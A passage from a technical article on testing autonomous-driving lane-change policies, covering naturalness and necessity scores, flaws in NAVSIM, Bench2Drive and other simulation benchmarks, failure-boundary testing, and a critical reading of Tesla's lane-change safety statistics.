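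One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths the recorded paths, using laser scans from both before and after each moment. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Waymo data is older and comes from several cities. Still, a car judged against smoothed recordings could seem unnaturally jerky only because its own path had not been smoothed. Both sets of recordings also include automated vehicles, so engineers who want a human standard must first separate out the human-driven ones.

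Another approach uses a statistical model of human driving to estimate how probable each action is in a given scene. Engineers can score a decision with the log loss described earlier, where a lower score means more typical behaviour. If the model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to staying in the lane and 30 per cent to moving left, staying scores 0.36 and moving left scores 1.20. Human drivers who choose in those proportions average 0.61. A policy that always stays averages 0.36, so it scores as more typical than the human drivers. Engineers should therefore compare the policy's spread of scores with the human spread instead of rewarding the lowest average.

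A policy can also score well on naturalness despite faults it learned by imitation. In the earlier example, a policy learned to move right in 30 per cent of cases because the recordings left out the drivers' destinations. A model trained on the same recordings would rate this behaviour as perfectly natural because it matches the training data.

### Human ratings

People can judge things that a distribution doesn't capture, such as whether a driver reacted in time. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which contains 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult situations. For a critical moment in a recording, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract 2 points for a problem with safety, traffic law or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, which includes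 hesitation and "unnecessary lane changes". They may subtract more when a path has several faults.

A new plan's score then depends on how close it comes to the rated paths after three and five seconds. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a plan gets the full score of a rated path if it is within 1 metre of it sideways and 4 metres lengthways at three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. Beyond a limit, the score falls tenfold for each additional distance equal to that limit. The plan's score at each of the two times is its best result across the rated paths, and the average of the two scores can't fall below 4.

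These tolerances are wide for a lane change. If raters give 10 to a path that stays in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, a plan that is 1 metre to the left of it after three seconds and 1.75 metres after five also gets 10, even though the middle of the car is then on the lane line. Xu and colleagues show a plan between two rated paths, one in each lane, that gets the minimum score of 4, but that plan was also too fast.

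The formula can also be harsh, giving a plan that changes lanes a 4 if none of the three rated paths does, even if the change is safe and sensible. But if the raters include an unnecessary though otherwise faultless change, a plan that follows it normally scores 9, only one point less than staying in the lane.

Raters can also see how the other vehicles moved later in the recording, which the policy could not know at the time. They may therefore call a lane change unnecessary because the slow lorry ahead soon turned off. They also choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, for example by starting to change lanes. The policy receives the car's past motion, so it may score well by continuing a movement it did not start. Lane changes make up 10.3 per cent of the situations and mostly avoid an obstacle or a collision, so the dataset is of little use for testing optional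 ones.

### Scoring an unnecessary lane change

To score whether a lane change was necessary, engineers first need a list of acceptable reasons. Shinde and colleagues specify two triggers, the route and an obstacle, which cover mandatory changes. An engineer can use the map and the traffic record to check whether the car needed the new lane for its route and whether anything blocked the old one.

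The obvious measure of a discretionary change is the time it saves. Suppose a car's target speed is 100 km/h and the vehicle ahead is doing 80. Passing it saves 12 seconds for every minute the car would have spent behind it. If the vehicle ahead is doing 97 km/h, the saving is only 1.8 seconds. An engineer might count a change as unnecessary if it saves less than 3 seconds a minute and doesn't help the car follow its route or benefit another road user. MOBIL could be used instead, because it also counts the benefit to other drivers.

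The calculation should use only what the car could have detected when it began the lane change. If the vehicle ahead was doing 80 km/h and then unexpectedly sped up, the change was reasonable even though it saved no time. Hindsight can also make a pointless change look useful if the old lane happens to slow down a minute later.

Any threshold is partly arbitrary. With a limit of 1 second a minute instead of 3, passing the vehicle travelling at 97 km/h would count as necessary. Engineers can therefore report the number of unnecessary changes per 100 kilometres at several thresholds, alongside the same figures for human drivers on the same road. They should score early moves for an exit separately. A car that changes lanes two kilometres before its exit has a valid reason, so the score should depend on whether it moved too soon for the traffic.

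The necessity score must also count lane changes that the car should have made but didn't. Otherwise, a policy that never leaves its lane would get the best possible score, even when it needs to change lanes to reach an exit. A good necessity score doesn't show that the policy acted for the right reason; the counterfactual tests described earlier are needed to check that.

The amount of braking a lane change can acceptably force on other vehicles also depends on how necessary the change is. Under Regulation 171, when the driver confirms a change, the system should aim not to slow an approaching vehicle unless the traffic makes it necessary. A test could apply the same idea more widely, allowing up to 3 m/s² of forced braking when a lane is about to end and almost none when the change would only let the car go slightly faster.

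### Separate scores for safe and natural

A common objection to naturalness as a goal is that human driving is often unsafe, and the measurements support it. Human drivers on Interstate 24 also moved into gaps shorter than the critical distance, though carmakers could reply that the formula is too strict. The near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied are stronger evidence. People made all of those cut-ins, and nearly two-thirds would have ended in a crash if the driver behind had not reacted.

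A lane change can be natural but unsafe, such as a quick move into a 15-metre gap in front of faster traffic, or safe but unnatural, such as a 15-second drift across an empty motorway. Averaging the safety and naturalness scores would hide this difference. A policy with 9 out of 10 for naturalness and 3 for safety might cause crashes, and one with the scores reversed would mostly annoy people, but both would average 6.

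It makes more sense to set a safety limit that every lane change must meet, and then compare naturalness among the policies that pass. Engineers can also choose a better human standard than the average driver. In the near-crash study, two-thirds of the drivers who had to brake were under 35, and the researchers doubted that the group was especially careful. Scoring naturalness against recordings of experienced drivers with no recent crashes would reward fewer bad habits.

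Naturalness still matters for safety, because other drivers rely on it to anticipate what a car will do. Shinde and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle can obey the law and still create hazards if it breaks unwritten norms such as courtesy and predictability. Very cautious behaviour can also create hazards. In dense traffic, where gaps of 51 metres are rare, a car that waits for one may reach the end of a closing lane and have to stop, with faster vehicles coming up behind.

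## Testing lane changes in simulation

Before a release, engineers need to measure gaps and forced braking in many lane changes, including some too dangerous to stage on a public road. Recordings and simulators can supply these, but the usual scores have little to do with lane changes, and some rank a sensible lane change below a dangerous plan.

### Distance from the recorded path

The oldest open-loop score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. Suppose the recorded driver stayed behind a lorry, while the policy plans to overtake along the five-second curve described earlier. After one, two and three seconds, the plan is 0.33, 1.21 and 2.29 metres to the side of the recorded path, an average error of 1.28 metres. A second policy plans to stay in the lane but drive half a metre per second faster than the recorded driver, towards the lorry. Its average error is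 1 metre, so it gets the better score.

A policy can have a small error on recorded drives without using camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. On the nuScenes recordings, its average error over three seconds was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for the planner VAD and 0.46 for UniAD.

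A network that plans without images can score well on nuScenes because 73.9 per cent of the dataset is straight driving, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. VAD planned almost as well when the researchers blanked out its cameras, but its plans became absurd when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second. The network without images did worse on a different measure, with plans that hit the edge of the road in 2.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent for UniAD.

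The finding helped turn researchers away from distance errors on nuScenes, but it doesn't hold everywhere. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that uses only the car's past motion at busy Beijing junctions. Its average error was 8.36 metres, compared with 0.89 for VAD and 1.08 for UniAD. Even there, the distance error ranked VAD above UniAD, although UniAD succeeded in 47 per cent of scenes when the two drove in a simulator and VAD in 35 per cent.

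Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the open-loop and closed-loop scores of seven published planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller open-loop distances always went with better closed-loop driving. With so few planners, this result could easily be chance.

### Short rollouts in NAVSIM

The NAVSIM benchmark scores a policy by the outcome of a short simulation instead of by distance. The policy receives one moment of a real recording and plans the next four seconds, and a simple model of a car then follows that plan. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, explains that the simulation makes it possible to score safety, comfort and progress. The test is still open-loop because the policy cannot revise its plan during the simulation.

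Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, present the current version, NAVSIM v2. Its score is:

score = collisions × road area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first four multiply the whole score, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero. History comfort checks whether the plan continues smoothly from the car's past motion.

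The lane-keeping term is zero if the car is more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds outside junctions. On the five-second curve, the car is more than half a metre from the centre of either lane from 1.2 seconds to at least 3.7 seconds. An ordinary lane change that starts at once therefore fails and loses 2/16 of the score, or 12.5 points out of 100. If the car instead turns back after one second, as in the earlier example of an abort, it is beyond half a metre for only about 1.3 seconds and passes, so a pointless swerve can score higher than a clean overtake.

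A filter removes this penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, so a lane change lowers the score only if the human didn't make it too. Overtaking can't make up for the penalty, because the progress term compares the plan with PDM-Closed, which never changes lanes, and has a maximum of 1. A car that stays behind the lorry, as PDM-Closed does, should already score close to 1.

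The extended comfort term checks whether successive plans agree. *CodeWAM* describes it as comparing the overlapping part of two plans made from adjacent observations, while *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes joining the two plans and checking the combined movement against comfort limits. In both descriptions the term is either 0 or 1, so a plan that flips between lanes loses at most 12.5 points on this term, and a justified abort can lose the same amount.

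NAVSIM v2 also adds a second stage, which tests whether a car that has drifted returns to its lane. Before any policy is tested, software renders new camera images from positions near where the human driver was four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the outermost positions put the middle of the car just over the line. The policy plans again from these positions, and the results from those closest to where its first plan ended count most.

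Cao and colleagues compared NAVSIM v2 with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The two-stage score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, and a one-stage version for 70 per cent. They had to leave out the lane-keeping and extended comfort terms because the closed-loop simulator didn't support them, so the comparison doesn't test the two terms that matter most for lane changes. Many published results, including those of Rao and colleagues, come from a one-stage version in which other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

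Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the original NAVSIM score and closed-loop driving performance across eight planners. Progress predicted closed-loop performance better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). A planner called SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions, staying within the road area and time to collision, but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since a slow car can lose points for running out of time. These figures are only a rough guide because the study covered just eight planners, which also differed in sensors and training data.

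### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark mentioned earlier, has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation, according to *ORION* (2025). *BLUE* (2026) lists the five skills the routes test as merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time and without a violation. The driving score described earlier gives partial credit, and *SafeDrive* (2026) lists its penalty factors as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, and 0.70 for running a red light or exceeding the time limit. A car that sideswipes another while merging but finishes the route scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. A car that completes 55 per cent of the route, then waits for a gap until time runs out, scores 55 × 0.70 = 38.5.

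None of those penalties covers a needless lane change, or one that the car starts, abandons and starts again. Bench2Drive also reports efficiency, which is the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's speed, measured at 20 points along the route (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Needless overtaking can raise that figure. The routes are also short. At 105 km/h, a car finishes a 150-metre route in about five seconds, just long enough for one lane change.

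### Comfort scores and borrowed steering

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, although it should be the benchmark's best measure of jerky or wavering steering. They ran eight released models on all 220 routes and logged each car's motion in every frame.

The comfort score divides each drive into one-second segments. A segment passes if six measures of acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits taken from human driving. The software contained several errors. It was set for 10 measurements a second, but CARLA records 20, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, nearly every segment failed if the car was moving and passed if it was stationary. Across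 the eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97.

Correcting the software only reduced the correlation to 0.66, because each second a car spent stationary still counted as comfortable. The researchers then divided each route into 100 equal distances instead of into seconds, so waiting no longer improved a car's score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

| Model | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Driving score |
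|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| ORION | 23.1 | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

The original scores suggested that models have to drive harshly to drive well. With the corrected scores, the researchers no longer detected this trade-off after controlling for speed, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one. The more serious problem for lane changes is that the original score barely distinguished smooth changes from violent ones, because both failed.

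A second fault was that Bench2Drive's default controller could override the model's steering. The controller calculated one steering angle from the model's plan and another towards the next target point on the route. It used the second angle whenever that angle was smaller or the tracking error was large, which happened in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. If a model planned to swerve around an obstacle, the controller could therefore make a gentler turn instead. By the same logic, it could hide a model's needless drift towards the next lane by steering the car back to the route.

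Two of the eight models, UniAD and VAD, used this controller. On a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 when the researchers stopped the controller from replacing its steering, and its success rate fell from 30 per cent to zero. VAD's score hardly changed. A simple program that ignored all sensors, drove at 5 metres per second and steered at the target points scored 48.6, almost as much as either model with the default controller. Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons, but UniAD's drop is far larger than the variation of about 5 points between runs that Wang and colleagues report for Bench2Drive.

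The target points were also further away in testing than in training, with a median distance of 64.6 metres in UniAD's test and 4.9 metres in the training data. Spacing them more like the training points raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. A bad lane change in such a test may therefore come from how the benchmark supplies the route.

### Failure boundaries

Engineers testing lane changes need to know both whether the car chose to go and whether it did so safely, but a driving score combines the two. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured them separately. They built seven sets of CARLA scenes, most of which vary one measured factor and keep the rest the same. For each value of the factor, they recorded how often the car attempted to pass (commitment) and how often it passed without contact (competence). A failure boundary is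 the value of the factor at which one of these rates crosses 50 per cent.

In one set, two parked cars narrow a corridor across twelve widths, from 3.64 metres to fully closed. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count the four corridors narrower than 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. TFv6, the driving policy from *LEAD*, started to attempt the corridor at about 2.82 metres and to pass it cleanly at 2.84. SimLingo attempted every width, even the closed corridor, but usually passed cleanly only above 3.38 metres.

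The researchers also calculated decision accuracy, the average of the rate of clean passes where passing is possible and the rate of stops where it isn't. A car that always stops scores 0.50. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the blocked corridor, and the last two also include two sets of scenes with oncoming traffic.

| Driver | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked | Average driving score | Decision accuracy |
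|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first version) | 3 | 44.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs but got the highest driving score in those runs, because it completed more of the route. BridgeDrive also never stopped, and pushed one parked car up to 55 metres, but it got the lowest score. The driving score therefore doesn't reliably favour either stopping or driving on.

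The scenes most like a lane change are left turns across oncoming traffic. Each driver had 29 runs in which the gaps were too short and the right decision was to wait. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6 and BridgeDrive in 3, while the others never waited. TF++ had stopped at every blocked corridor but drove into every one of these gaps. Stopping for a stationary obstacle is therefore poor evidence that a policy will refuse a short gap in the next lane.

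Some decisions may also have depended on details that shouldn't matter. In three runs with each of 14 objects, all placed equally far into a wide road, TFv6 passed 12 of the objects every time but didn't pass the vending machine in two runs or the plastic chair in two runs. These four cases in 42 runs are too few to confirm the effect. The expert is a poor standard for comparison, since it hit a vending machine in all 36 runs of another set although there was room to pass.

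None of the seven sets tests a motorway lane change, and the labels for moving traffic depend on a chosen safety margin. Changing that margin, and counting one narrow corridor as passable, reordered the drivers in the middle of the ranking but not the best and worst. With only three runs per scene, many differences between drivers ranked next to each other are also uncertain.

### How realistic the images are

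A driving policy may fail in a simulator because the images are unrealistic, or pass because the images leave out something it would handle badly on a real road. Yu and colleagues built DriveE2E to make CARLA simulations more like real traffic. They recorded 15 Beijing junctions with roadside cameras for more than 100 hours, rebuilt the junctions in CARLA and chose 800 scenes.

The traffic in DriveE2E is real, but the images are artificial. A vehicle detector trained on them scored 0.632 on similar images and 0.129 on real ones from nuScenes. DriveE2E attributes much of this drop to differences between cameras, and notes that detectors also get worse when they move between real cars with different sensors. Even so, the drop is large enough that a policy's response to a simulated shadow or lane marking is weak evidence of its response to a real one.

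Roadside cameras also record vehicles that a single car would miss. When Yu and colleagues removed all road users hidden from the test car, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, though another planner's score fell. Scenes rebuilt from one car's recording may therefore lack a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry, making a lane change look easier than it was.

Other simulators rebuild images from recordings. NAVSIM v2 uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs that software can render from new positions. The method suits small departures from the recorded path better than full lane changes. The test positions in NAVSIM v2 reach only 2 metres to the side, while a lane change moves the car about 3.5 metres. HUGSIM can follow a car further from the recorded path, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that its score rates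 the predicted trajectory instead of the path the car drove. Bulat and colleagues add that such simulators currently take too much computation for the many repeated runs needed to find failure boundaries.

### A grid of lane changes

A lane-change test could vary the gap, the closing speed and the distance to the exit. Suppose the car is driving at 100 km/h and needs to move into the left lane. Engineers test gaps of 10 to 80 metres in steps of 10, four closing speeds, and exits 300, 600 and 1,200 metres away, as well as a road with no exit. That gives 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 scenes. Running each scene 20 times, for 30 seconds per run, takes about 21 hours of simulated driving.

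Each scene needs a label before the test. Engineers could label a gap as usable if it exceeds the critical distance in Regulation 171, and as too short if the vehicle behind would have to brake at more than 4 m/s² after a 1.4-second reaction time to avoid a collision.

| Closing speed (km/h) | Too short below (m) | Usable above (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 |
| 30 | 20 | 51 |
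| 40 | 31 | 64 |

Gaps between the two limits have no clear right answer, so engineers should report them separately, much as Bulat and colleagues do with gaps that only a car already moving could use. Engineers can still check these gaps for contradictions. If the car accepts a 30-metre gap more often than a 50-metre one, with everything else the same, something other than gap size is affecting its decisions. In the oncoming-traffic scenes, several drivers did accept some smaller gaps more often than larger ones.

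Varying the exit distance tests whether the policy accepts gaps that are too short when it has little time left to change lanes. A car at 100 km/h reaches an exit 300 metres away in 11 seconds. It may reasonably accept a tighter gap than it would two kilometres earlier, but it should miss the exit rather than take a gap that is too short. On the road with no exit, a usable gap doesn't mean that the car should change lanes, so the test there should only check whether it refuses short gaps.

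### Repeats, versions and searches

A random seed fixes the starting point for a simulator's random choices, such as how traffic behaves. Engineers run each scene with several seeds to see how much the outcome depends on those choices. In CARLA, even the same seed may not reproduce a run. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with one seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. The car had made the same decision before the collision in every run, despite the different scores, so engineers should record when the car commits to a lane as well as the final result.

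Suppose two scenes from the grid each produce an unsafe lane change on their first run. Engineers then run each scene 20 more times and exclude the first run from the failure rate, because they chose the scenes for that result. The system fails once in scene A and 19 times in scene B. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 0.1 to 25 per cent in scene A and 75 to 99.9 per cent in scene B.

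Engineers can reproduce the fault in Scene B in almost every run. If its true failure rate is 95 per cent, two clean runs after a repair that did nothing would occur only once in 400 attempts. A repair is much harder to confirm in Scene A. If its true failure rate is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance of 20 clean runs even if the repair did nothing, and engineers need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

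Comparing software versions on the same scenes can reveal changes that the total number of failures does not show. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of the 128 scenes and the new one in 29. If the new version fails in 12 scenes that the old one passed and passes only 3 that the old one failed, two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5 per cent of the time. Engineers should also run the old version twice to see how many results change when the software does not.

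Bulat and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose original policy stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable ones. After further training of the whole network, it passed cleanly in all 35 and stopped in none of the 15. Its average decision accuracy across three sets of scenes rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a developer who watched only that average would have approved a robot that no longer stopped at blocked gaps. A driving policy trained to merge more readily could change in the same way.

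A search finds failures faster than a fixed grid. If the car refuses a 20-metre gap and accepts a 60-metre one, engineers can test 40 metres, then 30 or 50. They can locate the boundary to within 5 metres in three steps if they repeat each test often enough to trust the result. Other searches adjust several factors at once to find scenes with harder braking or a smaller remaining gap. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary driving, engineers have to weight each scene by how often it occurs on real roads.

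Searches can also find failures caused by faults in the simulator, so someone has to check each failure before attributing it to the policy. Of 23 objects that Bulat and colleagues considered for their scenes, seven tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. In another scene, the oncoming cars crashed into each other before the test car arrived.

### Faults that simulated traffic hides

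Replayed traffic can't respond to a lane change, so tests that use it miss some dangerous cut-ins. In the earlier example of a cut-in 40 metres ahead of faster traffic, the vehicles would collide after 4.8 seconds, but a NAVSIM plan lasts only four seconds. Wang and colleagues also point out that a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve, creating a danger that never appears in the replay.

In longer tests, the same rigidity can produce crashes that a human driver would have prevented. Yu and colleagues show a DriveE2E scene in which VAD competes for a lane too slowly and a car coming from the right rear hits it. The other car was replaying its recorded path and couldn't brake. Yu and colleagues attribute the crash to VAD's caution, but an attentive driver in the other car might well have avoided it. If developers respond by making the policy more assertive, they may be adapting it to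 traffic that never gives way.

*SimScale* (2025) and NAVSIM v2 both use the IDM to make other vehicles react in scenes rebuilt from recordings. This often makes lane changes look safer than they are, because a follower driven by the IDM brakes at once. In the earlier example of a 15-metre gap, a follower with no reaction time could avoid contact by braking at 2.3 m/s² instead of 10.4 m/s². With the parameters used earlier, the IDM gives a braking rate of more than 150 m/s² at that gap, so whether the simulation ends in a crash depends on how hard the simulator allows cars to brake.

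| Fault | With replayed traffic | With IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting in too close | missed if contact would come after the test ends | missed if the follower brakes instantly |
| Wavering at the lane line | nobody reacts, so it costs little | followers respond to the car ahead, not to its signals or hesitation |
| Failing to negotiate a gap | can't show up, because nobody makes room | can't show up, because the formula makes no room |
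| Needless change into an empty lane | missed unless the score checks for it | missed unless the score checks for it |

Engineers can reduce the first fault by giving simulated followers a realistic range of reaction times and a braking limit, and by continuing each run until the gap stops shrinking. Negotiation is harder to simulate. Yu and colleagues chose replayed traffic partly because existing models of reacting drivers can become unstable at busy junctions. A simulated follower that sometimes opens a gap, sometimes closes it and sometimes misreads a turn signal would test lane changes better, but only if it did each about as often as real drivers do.

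## Road evidence and official approval

Simulated drivers don't react quite like real ones, so the case for releasing a system also depends on evidence from roads. Tesla has published figures on 877 million lane changes in real traffic to support its application for European approval, but they don't establish whether the system changes lanes sensibly.

### Tesla's lane-change study

*Article 39* is Tesla's safety case for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), named after the EU provision on exemptions for new technology. One of its studies compares lane changes made under the supervised system with those made by drivers themselves, both in North America from 6 October to 26 November 2025.

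| Road | Who changed lanes | Lane changes | Minor collisions | Minor collisions per million | Emergency braking per million | Forward collision warnings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | supervised system | 163,035,595 | 8 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 77 |
| Highway | driver | 105,933,655 | 528 | 5.0 | 47 | 3,055 |
| Other roads | supervised system | 214,434,550 | 34 | 0.16 | 6.2 | 332 |
| Other roads | driver | 393,721,865 | 1,158 | 2.9 | 29 | 2,933 |

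Elsewhere in the dossier, Tesla defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but doesn't fire the airbags. On highways, the supervised system had one for every 20 million lane changes, while drivers changing lanes manually had one for every 200,000. On other roads, the supervised rate was about a nineteenth of the manual rate. No supervised lane change ended in a major collision, the kind that fires the airbags, but Tesla gives no matching figure for manual changes.

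All the cars in the study, including the control group, had the same generation of Tesla's computer, and all their owners had enabled the system, so the age of the cars can't explain the gap.

However, a human supervised every lane change, so the results describe the system and the driver together. If a driver cancels a dangerous change in time, the study records no collision. Tesla argues that supervision is part of the safety design and that judging the system's manoeuvres alone would be a mistake. This is a fair argument about whether to allow a supervised product, but it does not establish how often the policy starts a lane change that a human has to stop.

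Tesla also acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Owners choose when to engage the system, and they may take over in heavy rain or a crowded merge. Suppose a lane change carries a collision risk of 2 in a million in easy conditions and 20 in a million in hard ones, whoever is driving. If 95 per cent of the system's changes and half of the manual ones take place in easy conditions, the system's rate is 2.9 per million and the manual rate is 11. The system then looks almost four times as safe, even though the risk is the same for both in the same conditions. A hundredfold gap would need a far more extreme difference in conditions, so conditions probably don't explain all of it.

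### Lane changes the study leaves out

Tesla counts a lane change only when the car crosses a lane marking with its turn signal on. Its figures therefore leave out cars that drift into the next lane without signalling, a fault that learned policies might produce. They also leave out cars that signal and move towards the line but turn back before crossing it.

Harmless but needless lane changes lower the collision rate per lane change. Suppose a system has 10 collisions in 10 million necessary changes. If a new version has the same number of collisions but makes another 10 million needless changes on empty roads, its rate halves. A rate per kilometre would not have this flaw, but the lane-change study gives no distances.

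The study also provides little evidence about how lane changes affect the driver behind. Forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking respond to dangers ahead of the car. If a Tesla cuts in and forces the driver behind to brake at 5 m/s², the Tesla may record neither a warning nor emergency braking.

### Who had control before the collision

A driver who sees a bad lane change coming may grab the wheel a second before impact. In its separate study of all collisions, Tesla attributes a collision to the system if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla states no such rule for the lane-change study. If that study classifies collisions by who had control at impact, it counts some of the system's failures as manual collisions.

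The effect could be large because the system had so few collisions. If 100 of the 528 manual highway collisions had followed a late takeover, the system's rate would be 84 per cent below the manual rate instead of 99 per cent. The two rates would be equal if about 317 of the collisions, or 60 per cent, had followed a late takeover. Even a five-second rule would miss some cases, because a driver might take over early in a slow lane change and collide six seconds later.

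Tesla's other figures give reason to check the lane-change study's collision result. Across all highway driving from January to October 2025, the system's rate of minor collisions per mile was 48 per cent of the manual rate, compared with 1 per cent in the lane-change study. Emergency braking during highway lane changes occurred at 18 per cent of the manual rate, a less extreme difference than the study's 1 per cent for collisions.

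The manual collision rate in the lane-change study is also surprisingly high. Drivers had 0.84 minor collisions per million highway miles in the larger study and 5.0 per million highway lane changes in the lane-change study. If both figures applied to the same drivers, they could make at most one signalled lane change every 9.6 km, and even that rate would require every minor highway collision to happen during one. Yet according to Tesla's data, drivers on highways use a turn signal about every 2.2 km.

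Not all of those signals lead to lane changes, and the two studies cover different cars and months. Owners who leave easy driving to the system may also have more collisions when they drive themselves. But misclassified takeovers, or another difference in how the studies record collisions, could produce the same pattern. Tesla could resolve this by publishing, for each collision, when the system was last active and whether the driver or the system started the lane change.

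### Turn signals and glances

On European highways, Tesla's test cars used their turn signals 24 per cent more often per mile with the system engaged than customers did when driving themselves. On other roads, they used them 49 per cent more often. Tesla presents this as more consistent signalling.

The higher signal use could equally mean that the system changes lanes more often. If a human driver signals 80 of 100 lane changes, a car would signal 25 per cent more by signalling all 100, or by making 125 and signalling 80 per cent of them. The test cars may also have followed routes with more turns. In North America, where customers drove in both groups, the system signalled 7 per cent more on highways and about 1 per cent less elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart requires the share of lane changes that were signalled, which can't be calculated if a study records only signalled changes.

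Tesla also checked whether drivers were paying attention. Of 513 million supervised lane changes in North America, 2.5 per cent came within seven seconds after a warning to look at the road or hold the wheel. Tesla concludes that distraction is rare, though this share amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months.

In Europe, cabin cameras recorded where Tesla's engineering drivers looked in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line. With the system engaged, about 92 per cent looked at least once at a mirror, a side window or the screen. When driving by hand, 91 per cent did so before moving left and 81 per cent before moving right. Most looks came well before the crossing, which suggests that the lane change rarely surprised these drivers. They were trained staff, but Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results. The figures also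 include glances at the screen, which may not show whether the gap is safe.

### How many clean lane changes are enough

Before a release, developers have no customer fleet running the new version, so they have to rely on far fewer lane changes. If the collision risk per change is *p*, the chance of *n* changes without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* changes without a collision, developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per change is below about 3/*n*.

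| Event | Manual rate per million highway changes | Clean changes needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor collision | 5.0 | 600,000 |
| Emergency braking | 47 | 63,000 |
| Forward collision warning | 3,055 | 1,000 |

A hundred test cars each making 100 highway lane changes a day would need two months to reach 600,000. Tesla's North American customers make that many in less than five hours. If one collision occurs during the test, the number of lane changes needed rises to about 950,000.

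A good system can also fail this test. If its true risk is half the manual rate, it would average 1.5 collisions in 600,000 lane changes and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. A collision during the test therefore doesn't show that the system is worse than a human driver.

Warnings and emergency braking are more common than crashes, so measuring how often they occur takes fewer lane changes. However, they are useful only if they predict the harm being studied. For example, a thousand lane changes without a forward-collision warning give almost no evidence of whether the car cuts off drivers behind it.

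The European part of Tesla's dossier is small by this standard. Its study of drivers' glances includes 16,013 supervised lane changes. Even with no collisions, that sample would only put an upper limit on the risk of about 187 collisions per million lane changes, which is 38 times the manual highway rate in North America.

Tesla's test cars covered about 1.6 million km in Europe with the system engaged and had no collisions. At the rates for European customers driving by hand, that distance would produce about 0.8 minor collisions, so a system no safer than those customers would have a 45 per cent chance of having none. Tesla's staff drove 3.1 million km by hand without a collision. The European record is some evidence against gross faults, but it can't show that the system is safer than a human driver.

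These calculations are valid only if the software and the roads stay the same. A new version may have a fault that the old one lacked, so the old version's clean record applies to it only if engineers have good reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

### Silent trials

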